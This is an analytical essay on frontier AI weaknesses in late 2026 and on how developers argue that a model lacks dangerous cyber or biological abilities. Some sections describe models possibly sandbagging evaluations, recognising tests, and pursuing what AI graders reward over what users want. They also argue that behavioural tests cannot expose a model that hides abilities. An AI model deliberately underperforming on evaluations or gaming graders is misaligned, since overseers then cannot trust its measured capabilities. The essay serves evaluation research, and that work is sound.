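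Even these entries may not last. thezvi mentions, but has not assessed, a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Somebody produced it with Claude and wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the hypothesis. Until they do, it is too early to say either that AI has proved the hypothesis or that it cannot.

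### What the best scores cost

Users with ordinary budgets can't get some of the strongest results. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists $26.54 and 44.1 minutes per task for the model that leads its Intelligence Index. The model was the most expensive of the 73 compared and the second slowest. At the next lower effort setting, it only ties with GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone who can't afford the top setting may truthfully say that Fable 5.2 fails at tasks it completes for customers who pay more.

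In Anthropic's most striking demonstration, one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system, the Hindustan Times reports. The model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself and other agents, which wrote and tested code around the clock for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own windows, file storage and login screen. As with the iPhone app, one reported success is weak evidence of how often such an effort would succeed.

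High cost is probably the kind of weakness that disappears fastest. In November, about ten weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15 per cent of the cost per task.

### The list in December 2026

| Weakness | Newest evidence | Conditions | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing every part of a computer task | Claude Fable 5.1, September | Strict scoring, blocked tasks count as zero | Unreliable success |
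| Business workflows | Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, November | AutomationBench | Unreliable success |
| Getting the same answer right every time | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Five attempts per question | Unreliable success |
| Expert questions | Claude Fable 5.1, September | With tools | Unreliable success |
| Admitting ignorance | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Max effort | Unreliable success |
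| Complete answers about code | GPT-6.2 Sol, November | Codex harness, max effort | Unreliable success |
| Controlling robots | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, November | RoboDojo and Ember-0 | Unreliable success |
| Top scores on the Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2, November | $26.54 and 44 minutes per task | High cost |
| Judging what is new in research | Claude Mythos 5.2, November | Expert opinion, no error rate | Poorly tested |
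| Understanding what a user wants | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Users' reports | Poorly tested |
| Proving the twin prime conjecture | GPT-6 Astra, September | Helped to narrow the gap to 186 | No success reported |

Seven of the eleven entries are cases of unreliable success, and for nearly all of them the companies publish no human score. The AutomationBench figures, for example, don't show whether an experienced office worker would score 60 per cent or 98. A human score would help show whether the result is a machine weakness, because if people did no better, the test might be too hard, unclear or faulty, as many software tests turned out to be.

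### Why does GPT-6.2 Astra misread its users?

The complaint that GPT-6.2 Astra does not understand what people want has more possible explanations than any other entry. thezvi, who collected reactions in the ten days after its release, concluded that the model has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and often does more than anyone requested. Most of the feedback he saw was negative. The media company Every tried the model on its real work with a team of 30, and nobody who tried it switched back to it. The team found that it stopped too soon when building a whole program and kept returning to the same design choices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company has more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

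Several users, however, praised the model for mathematics, code review and hard scientific problems. On one part of GDPx, a benchmark that thezvi cites, Astra scored 37.6 per cent, four times the previous best, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. To pass Harvey LAB-AA, a model must meet every requirement in a detailed legal brief. OpenAI reports that Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2.

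OpenAI had also claimed in September that GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, handled ambiguous instructions better. According to the launch announcement, Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the result. Earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and neglected the original request, and OpenAI claimed to have improved this too. The November complaints concern Astra's successor, so the claims may have been true of Astra but not of the newer model.

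At least five explanations fit these reports.

Astra may be unable to infer unstated wishes. This would explain why it does well with a detailed legal brief and badly with a casual request. Some users also say it works well as Claude's subagent, perhaps because Claude supplies the details that a human user leaves out.

Astra may understand what the user wants and still pursue something else. thezvi suspects that Astra is very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly. If OpenAI's training rewarded work that looked thorough, Astra would add features nobody requested, even when it understood the user wanted a small change.

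A failure may come from the product around the model. One user found Astra basically unusable at first because it refused his requests, then found it good after an update. The update came quickly, so it may have changed hidden instructions or filters rather than the model's weights.

Users may be giving Astra instructions and saved notes written for Claude, which many of them had used for months. One satisfied user suggested that Astra might do well on some questions only because it didn't have those instructions and notes.

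Finally, the reports may be unrepresentative. Dissatisfied users are more likely to post than satisfied ones, and readers of an AI newsletter are not typical customers.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would collect 200 real requests from people in different jobs. Before seeing any results, each person would write a private note saying what they wanted, what they did not want and how much work they expected. Astra would then handle each request three times, starting a fresh session each time. First it would only write down what it thought the person wanted, then it would do the job from the request alone, and finally it would do the job with the note included. Human freelancers would also do the first two tasks, and the people who made the requests would judge all the results without knowing who or what had produced them.

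| Explanation | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Astra cannot infer unstated wishes | Its descriptions are wrong where the freelancers' are right, and its work improves greatly with the note |
| Astra understands but pursues something else | Its descriptions are right, but its work departs from them, even with the note |
| The product is at fault | The same requests succeed through the plain developer interface |
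| Users' old instructions are at fault | The work improves when the saved notes and instructions are removed |
| The reports are unrepresentative | Judges rate the work about as highly as that of rival models |

Suppose Astra describes the person's wishes correctly in 180 of the 200 cases, but only 120 of the finished jobs respect them. Then in at least 60 cases, Astra failed despite having described the goal correctly. This would all but rule out the first explanation as the main one. It would not show that Astra was pursuing something else, because Astra might have lost track of the goal during a long job. To check, the researchers could stop some jobs halfway and have Astra describe the goal again.

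Comparing Astra with freelancers is useful because some requests contain too little information for anybody. If a manager wants a shorter report but only writes "make the report better", a freelancer may well make it longer too. When the freelancers and Astra fail on the same requests, the requests are at fault, and the useful skill is asking a question before starting. The judges should therefore record whether Astra and each freelancer asked one.

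The first two explanations look more likely than the others from the reports so far, since the complaints come from many people with different products and habits, and the successes cluster where somebody has spelled out the task. The reports don't show which of the two is right. Users can work around either problem by writing longer instructions, although that will help less if the second explanation is right. The difference matters more to OpenAI, which would need to teach the model a new skill if it cannot infer what people want, but change its rewards if it pursues the wrong thing. In the second case, teaching the model to understand people better might only make it better at impressing its graders.

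### Broad competence or unproven robustness?

On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can learn and reason as broadly as people do. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

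The best argument for this reading is that one model does so many different things well. Astra and its successor are at or near the top in mathematics, legal work, spreadsheets, scientific computing and robot control, and it is hard to see how narrow preparation for each test could explain all of that. The weaknesses are also shrinking quickly. On AutomationBench, which tests office work, a score of 18 per cent in July had tripled by November. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning it is far stronger at some tasks than at others.

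Gary Marcus draws a different conclusion from similar facts. In September, he thought that nobody knew how robust GPT-6 Astra was, and that it would do better on tasks where a program can check the answer than on open-ended work. ARC Prize also warned that its own games do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, Live Science reports.

The reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra in November fit his expectation fairly well. Much of the praise was for mathematics and other hard technical problems, while many of the complaints were about writing, design and judgement. But users have complained about the judgement of every model so far, so the complaints would have fitted his view however good Astra was. Progress in robot control is some evidence against his view. Controlling a robot is messier than solving a mathematics problem, yet the best language model's score on RoboDojo more than doubled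 between September and November.

OpenAI and Marcus disagree partly because they care about different kinds of score. OpenAI publishes a model's best result at any effort setting, which is the right figure for showing that the model can do a task. Marcus wants to know how often the model will do the task in situations nobody prepared it for, which a best result doesn't measure.

OpenAI's closest attempt at an answer is GDPval v2, an internal benchmark of long projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than its predecessor. OpenAI selected the projects, ran the tests and published the result. The result would be more convincing to sceptics if an outside group repeated the exercise with new projects, ran the model several times on each and had professionals do the same work from the same briefs.

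## Can a developer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

A developer loses customers when its model fails at office work, but it may cite the model's failure at breaking into computer networks as a reason to release it. Researchers call this an inability argument, which claims that the system is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe it as one of four ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a given setting. A developer can also argue that outside controls would stop the system, that it could do harm but reliably won't, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. The inability argument needs no safeguards, but it has to hold even if somebody runs the model on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. It has six premises:

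1. A red team (specialists who think like attackers) has identified how users or the model itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the proxy tasks require.
5. The model will still fail them as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
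6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful plans as the users and the model are.

Clymer and colleagues expect the sixth premise to be hard to defend, because no red team will find the best possible harness for every task. A developer could argue that better harnesses will add little, or promise to watch for them and repeat the assessment. For the fourth premise, they considered training on demonstrations the best method available in 2024. They count a model's failure after such training as strong evidence, but only about the strategies in the demonstrations. They give less weight to failure after reinforcement learning, which missed some of the abilities hidden in password-locked models.

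### From a feared attack to a test

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out the argument for cyberattacks. It starts from the claim that releasing a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks this into smaller claims until a tester can check each one. In one of its risk models, the system helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The final claim might be that the system did no better than the apprentices on a set of these exercises.

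Every step depends on an assumption. Goemans and colleagues write down each assumption as a side-claim, with the reasons it might be false. One side-claim is that the list of risks is complete and that the risks are acceptable when added together. Suppose a regulator accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the developer shows that each of 20 independent scenarios has exactly that chance. The total risk is then about 2 per cent, about 20 times the limit.

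To keep the list short, a developer tests only the easiest harmful scenarios, assuming that a model too weak for those is probably too weak for the rest. This is unsafe because the tasks that are easy for people are often not the ones that are easy for models, so a model might fail a beginner's exercise and still manage some part of an expert's attack.

A developer can also choose the wrong proxy task. Failing a task is evidence of safety only if any model that could cause the harm could also do the task. If the task is harder than causing the harm, a model may fail it and still be dangerous. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a set of realistic hacking challenges, and the 15 hardest remained unsolved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In the same tests, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely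 used systems. A developer who had used only those 15 challenges as proxies would have seen Astra fail them all and could have wrongly concluded that it lacked dangerous hacking abilities.

No proxy task can cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a promise to revise the argument if something new appears. This offers less protection when a model's weights are public, because the developer can't take back the copies.

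### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models High but not Critical.

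The main evidence was an internal test called VulnLMP. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-defended software, a harness for pursuing many lines of research at once, and a large computing budget. Separate programs checked whether each crash was a real security problem. Over several days, Sol found plausible flaws and turned some of them into parts of an exploit, including one that GPT-5.5 had failed to develop. It never produced a complete working attack, which OpenAI attributed mainly to poor judgement about which leads deserved more work.

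The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), names the browsers Chromium and Firefox among the targets and limits the result to "the conditions tested". It adds that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way that people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI also describes all its capability results as a lower bound, since the model might do better with more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness. OpenAI had decided that the evidence was good enough for release with safeguards, but by its own account it had not proved inability. The table compares that evidence with the six premises.

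| Premise | Evidence on GPT-5.6 Sol | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans identified | Three main scenarios: attacks on industrial control systems, a flaw that spreads by itself, theft of billions from banks | Attacks of a new kind |
| Suitable proxy tasks | Complete exploits of well-defended software | Attackers may get in with stolen passwords and need no such exploit |
| Failure after fine-tuning | Failure with a research harness and a large budget | Any reported fine-tuning on the task |
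| Fine-tuning shown to work | None | The whole premise |
| Stability during use | Phased release and monitoring | Harnesses that did not exist in July |
| Red team as good as attackers | Tests by Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute | Knowledge of what the best attackers can do |

VulnLMP matches the first Critical condition well. That condition matches the three scenarios less well, since a criminal group might rob a bank with Sol's help without using an unknown browser flaw. The fifth premise is also doubtful. After the release, OpenAI's staff nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two memory settings, and nobody can rule out a similar gain in hacking.

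OpenAI did not test Terra and Luna separately on VulnLMP. It reasoned that they can't do anything Sol can't, because they are smaller than Sol and do worse on simpler tests. The conclusion is probably right, but the reasoning again assumes that a weaker model is weaker at everything.

### What the outside testers found

Irregular reported that Sol was about as good as GPT-5.5 at offensive hacking, or slightly better. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges that involve unknown flaws in current products, but none of the nine in the hardest group. By the zero-success bound, nine failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 28 per cent on such challenges. Irregular also noted that Sol had trouble with well-defended targets and with keeping an operation hidden and coordinated.

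The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Sol on simulated company networks. Sol completed a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It never completed the attack on a second, slightly better defended network, but it reached step 21 of 23 in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak defences if it had access and was told to.

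In December, AISI published another result for Sol, which amounts to an independent check on OpenAI's July verdict. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with strong security controls and no planted way in. Sol failed every attempt. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 12 times out of 12, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

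The Astra results make Sol's failure more informative. Two other models succeeded, so the task was possible. If AISI used the same setup for all three, that setup was good enough for a capable model, and the two successes serve as what biologists call a positive control. Sol might still succeed with a harness designed for it.

Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

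Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways AISI's test differed from a real attack: the models had no safeguards, no human defenders were watching, one standard Windows protection was off, and a mistake in the network's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against concluding that AI can now reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The easier test conditions weaken the claim that Astra can break into a well-defended organisation, but they strengthen the evidence that Sol can't, since Sol failed even with them.

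### Biology, where nobody can run the real test

OpenAI also rated GPT-5.6 High in biological and chemical risk and ruled out Critical. High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical means it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without human involvement. The table lists OpenAI's proxy tasks and the best score OpenAI reports for any GPT-5.6 model on each.

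| Level | Proxy task | Best score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.5% | 31% |
| High | Correcting published laboratory protocols | 43.5% | 54% |
| High | Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 84.1% | 80% |
| High | Correcting unpublished protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% |
| Critical | Predicting how well variants of a viral shell package | 0.529 | 0.600 |
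| Critical | Identifying the one protein in five that binds to a target | 7.6% | 30% |
| Critical | Designing DNA sequences better than a free program does | 13.7% | 90% |

The models passed three of the four High thresholds, and OpenAI treated them as High as a precaution. OpenAI left open the possibility that laboratory studies with real people might change this conclusion. The models passed none of the Critical thresholds.

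In the protein test, exactly one of the five candidates in each problem binds, but OpenAI didn't tell the model how many to choose, and it allowed four attempts. Someone who knew nothing about proteins except that there was one right answer would choose it 20 per cent of the time. With four independent guesses, they would be right at least once in 59 per cent of problems, far above both Sol's score and the threshold. So unless the scoring is stricter than OpenAI's description suggests, Sol may have scored low more because it named too many or too few proteins than because it couldn't tell them apart. Repeating the test with the number stated and a threshold well above guessing would settle the matter.

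OpenAI still has to persuade others that such tasks represent the real danger. For GPT-6.2, it added an exploratory test in which the model invents new methods in computational biology, because open-ended creativity might lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying "we believe" that performance combined with novelty is a useful proxy for this. Goemans and colleagues would want evidence for that belief, such as expert judgement or an experiment with people of known ability.

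The nonprofit SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, concluded that the model could give substantial help to some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience. Such help falls between the High level, which concerns novices and known threats, and the Critical level, which concerns experts and new threats. A model can therefore help experts a great deal with known threats without changing its rating.

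### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that after a few days of internal tests it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, but it was treating the threshold as reached until somebody could show otherwise.

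The positive finding came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra built a complete attack on a well-defended browser that ended with commands running on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. A few working exploits from Astra nearly settled the question that months of failure by Sol had left partly open. OpenAI still had to generalise, because the definition requires success against "many" systems and the announcement describes only a few.

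Anthropic took the first of these steps in biology in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse without having determined that the model needed them. It said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model. In the same announcement, it ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level of protections and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 needed the stricter ones. OpenAI later made the same two judgements about GPT-5.6 in biology, taking precautions at the lower threshold and claiming that the model lacked the ability described by the higher one.

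This case differs from Astra in whether further testing could settle the question. A tester can let a model attack a browser in a sealed environment and see whether the attack succeeds. Nobody can responsibly test a model by having it help make a biological weapon, so biologists rely on proxy tasks and studies with harmless substitutes. As a result, a precautionary verdict in biology may never be replaced by a firmer one, while in cybersecurity that may take only weeks.

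### What precaution costs

A developer can make either of two mistakes. If it wrongly claims inability, it releases a dangerous model with too few safeguards. If it wrongly assumes danger, it delays the model and obstructs honest users. Suppose p is the probability that the model has the ability, L is the loss that the safeguards would prevent if it does, and C is what the safeguards cost. Precaution is worthwhile when

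p × L > C

If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of the safeguards, the developer should apply them unless the probability of that loss is below 0.1 per cent. Few tests can show that the probability is that low, so precaution makes sense for catastrophic risks but not for minor ones such as typing errors.

Precautions also have drawbacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. According to Infobae, OpenAI concedes that GPT-6.2 is less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks. This affects defenders who are looking for flaws before attackers find them. If attackers have another model of similar strength and defenders don't, the precaution can increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

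A precautionary rating also gives outsiders less information than they may think. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol are both rated High in cybersecurity, although Luna is clearly weaker. The High rating in biology means the developer could not rule out that GPT-5.6 can guide a novice in making a weapon, but it does not prove that the model can.

### Refusals and safeguards

Whether GPT-5.4 reached the 80 per cent threshold on OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge depended on how OpenAI treated refusals. The model scored 65 per cent when refusals counted as failures, and 83.8 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct.

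Counting refusals as correct answers is a sensible rule when arguing that a model lacks an ability. The model would probably have got some of those questions wrong, so the adjusted score is an upper bound. If that score is still below the threshold, refusals can't explain why the model failed to reach it. The rule would badly overstate ability if someone used it to rank models.

If the developer gives testers a version that does not refuse, they don't have to guess whether a failure reflects refusal or inability. SecureBio tested such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and later several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark of sensitive requests that an early version, without the outer filters, rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.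 A tester with access only to the updated version would have recorded failure on every task, even though the early version attempted most of them.

Such safeguards may make the product safe, but the model still has the ability, so they support a control argument rather than an inability argument. OpenAI's ratings concern the ability itself, while its case for releasing Astra, which it had just rated Critical, rests on safeguards. This fits Clymer and colleagues' prediction that developers would rely on inability at first and turn to control as their models became stronger.

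### Could the model be failing on purpose?

Sandbagging is harder to rule out than refusal because the model gives no sign of it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave GPT-5.6 Sol a reason to answer questions wrongly and found that its accuracy did not drop. In another Apollo sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that misunderstands a test would have difficulty hiding the right ability.

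Sol mentioned in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples that it might be in an alignment test, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that Sol might be less aware of being tested or might only be showing it less. By November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the High-level biology tests also fell slightly. thezvi worries that the drop could be sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though he says he worries about sandbagging generally and cares less about these particular scores.

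A small drop in score can have an ordinary explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored lower than GPT-5.5 on some biology tests, and OpenAI suggested that the tests had become too easy to distinguish the models and that the difference was noise. On a test with 60 questions, one question changes the score by 1.7 percentage points. But an unexplained drop from one model to its successor is an easily noticed warning sign, and testers should repeat the test with other methods before reporting that the ability is missing.

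### A proof that depends on cooperation

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a preprint from October, argues that no amount of questioning can close this gap. The theory describes both the tester and the model by the differences they can perceive. If two inputs look the same to a system, they belong to the same cell, and the cells together form what mathematicians call a partition. A system's reply to an input s is

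reply = E(P(s))

where P(s) is what the system perceives and E is its rule for turning that into a reply. If P(s) is the same for two inputs, the replies must be the same too.

Suppose a tester can tell red from blue but not light blue from dark blue. A model that cannot tell red from blue must give the same answer to both, so a tester who tries both will see it get at least one wrong. A model that can also tell the two blues apart can answer "blue" to both, and the tester will not discover the extra ability. A pass therefore shows that the model can distinguish at least as much as the tester can, but it sets no upper limit on what the model can distinguish.

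For a safety test, a model's failures matter more than its successes. A model that can tell red from blue can still use a rule E that gives both the same reply, which makes its replies identical to those of a colour-blind model. Mahran concludes that behavioural tests can show that a model draws a distinction, but cannot show that it lacks one unless the model cooperates. A safety case based only on such tests has to assume that the model was trying to do well.

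The proof assumes that a system's replies depend only on what it perceives of the current input, with no memory of earlier questions. (Any random number used in choosing a reply counts as part of the input.) It also assumes that the model can use any rule E, however hard it is to compute. This second assumption favours the model, because imitating a weaker system perfectly over thousands of questions is itself difficult, and a model that misunderstands most of a test's purpose would probably make mistakes. The theory concerns the ability to tell things apart, which is necessary for a task but not sufficient. For example, a model might recognise a flaw in a program but be unable to exploit it.

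Mahran uses the theory to interpret published findings and derive testable predictions. One is that if a model's concealment survives better elicitation, pushing the model harder will not expose it, but a tester who can perceive finer differences may. Until somebody tests these predictions, the theory explains why certainty is unavailable but does not estimate how often real models conceal anything.

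A developer who fine-tunes a model relies less on its cooperation than one who only asks it questions, at least if the model can't resist the training. In the experiments with password-locked models, training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring back a hidden ability. This result is consistent with the position of Mahran, who counts a retrained model as a different system.

### What developers have to do

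OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires tests that approximate everything the attackers OpenAI has in mind could get out of a model. Testers should use the highest settings, a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best harness available. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, testers should add methods such as fine-tuning. OpenAI did not publish GPT-5.6's weights, which may explain why the card reports no fine-tuning on the cyber tasks.

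Anthropic's October 2024 policy was stricter on this point. Testers had to assume that somebody might steal the weights or get around the safeguards, and to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, a better harness and expert prompts. Clymer and colleagues make a similar assumption when they ask what people could do with an unrestricted model. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 leave out fine-tuning, which matters if theft is a serious possibility, because fine-tuning is one of the most effective things a thief could do with the weights.

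The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art on models that pose systemic risks. They must minimise the risk that testers draw out too little of a model's ability or that the model deceives them, for instance by sandbagging. The code mentions methods such as using more computing power, better harnesses and tools, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. At a minimum, testers must elicit as much as the relevant attackers could and match the conditions in which people will use the model.

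That minimum is close to the sixth premise and just as difficult to check, because attackers don't publish their methods. Testers also have limited time, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as the model is available. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, delivered its first findings four days later and its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. Neither the code nor the two companies' policies specify how many failed attempts, or how low a rate of missed abilities, would entitle a developer to claim that a model lacks an ability.
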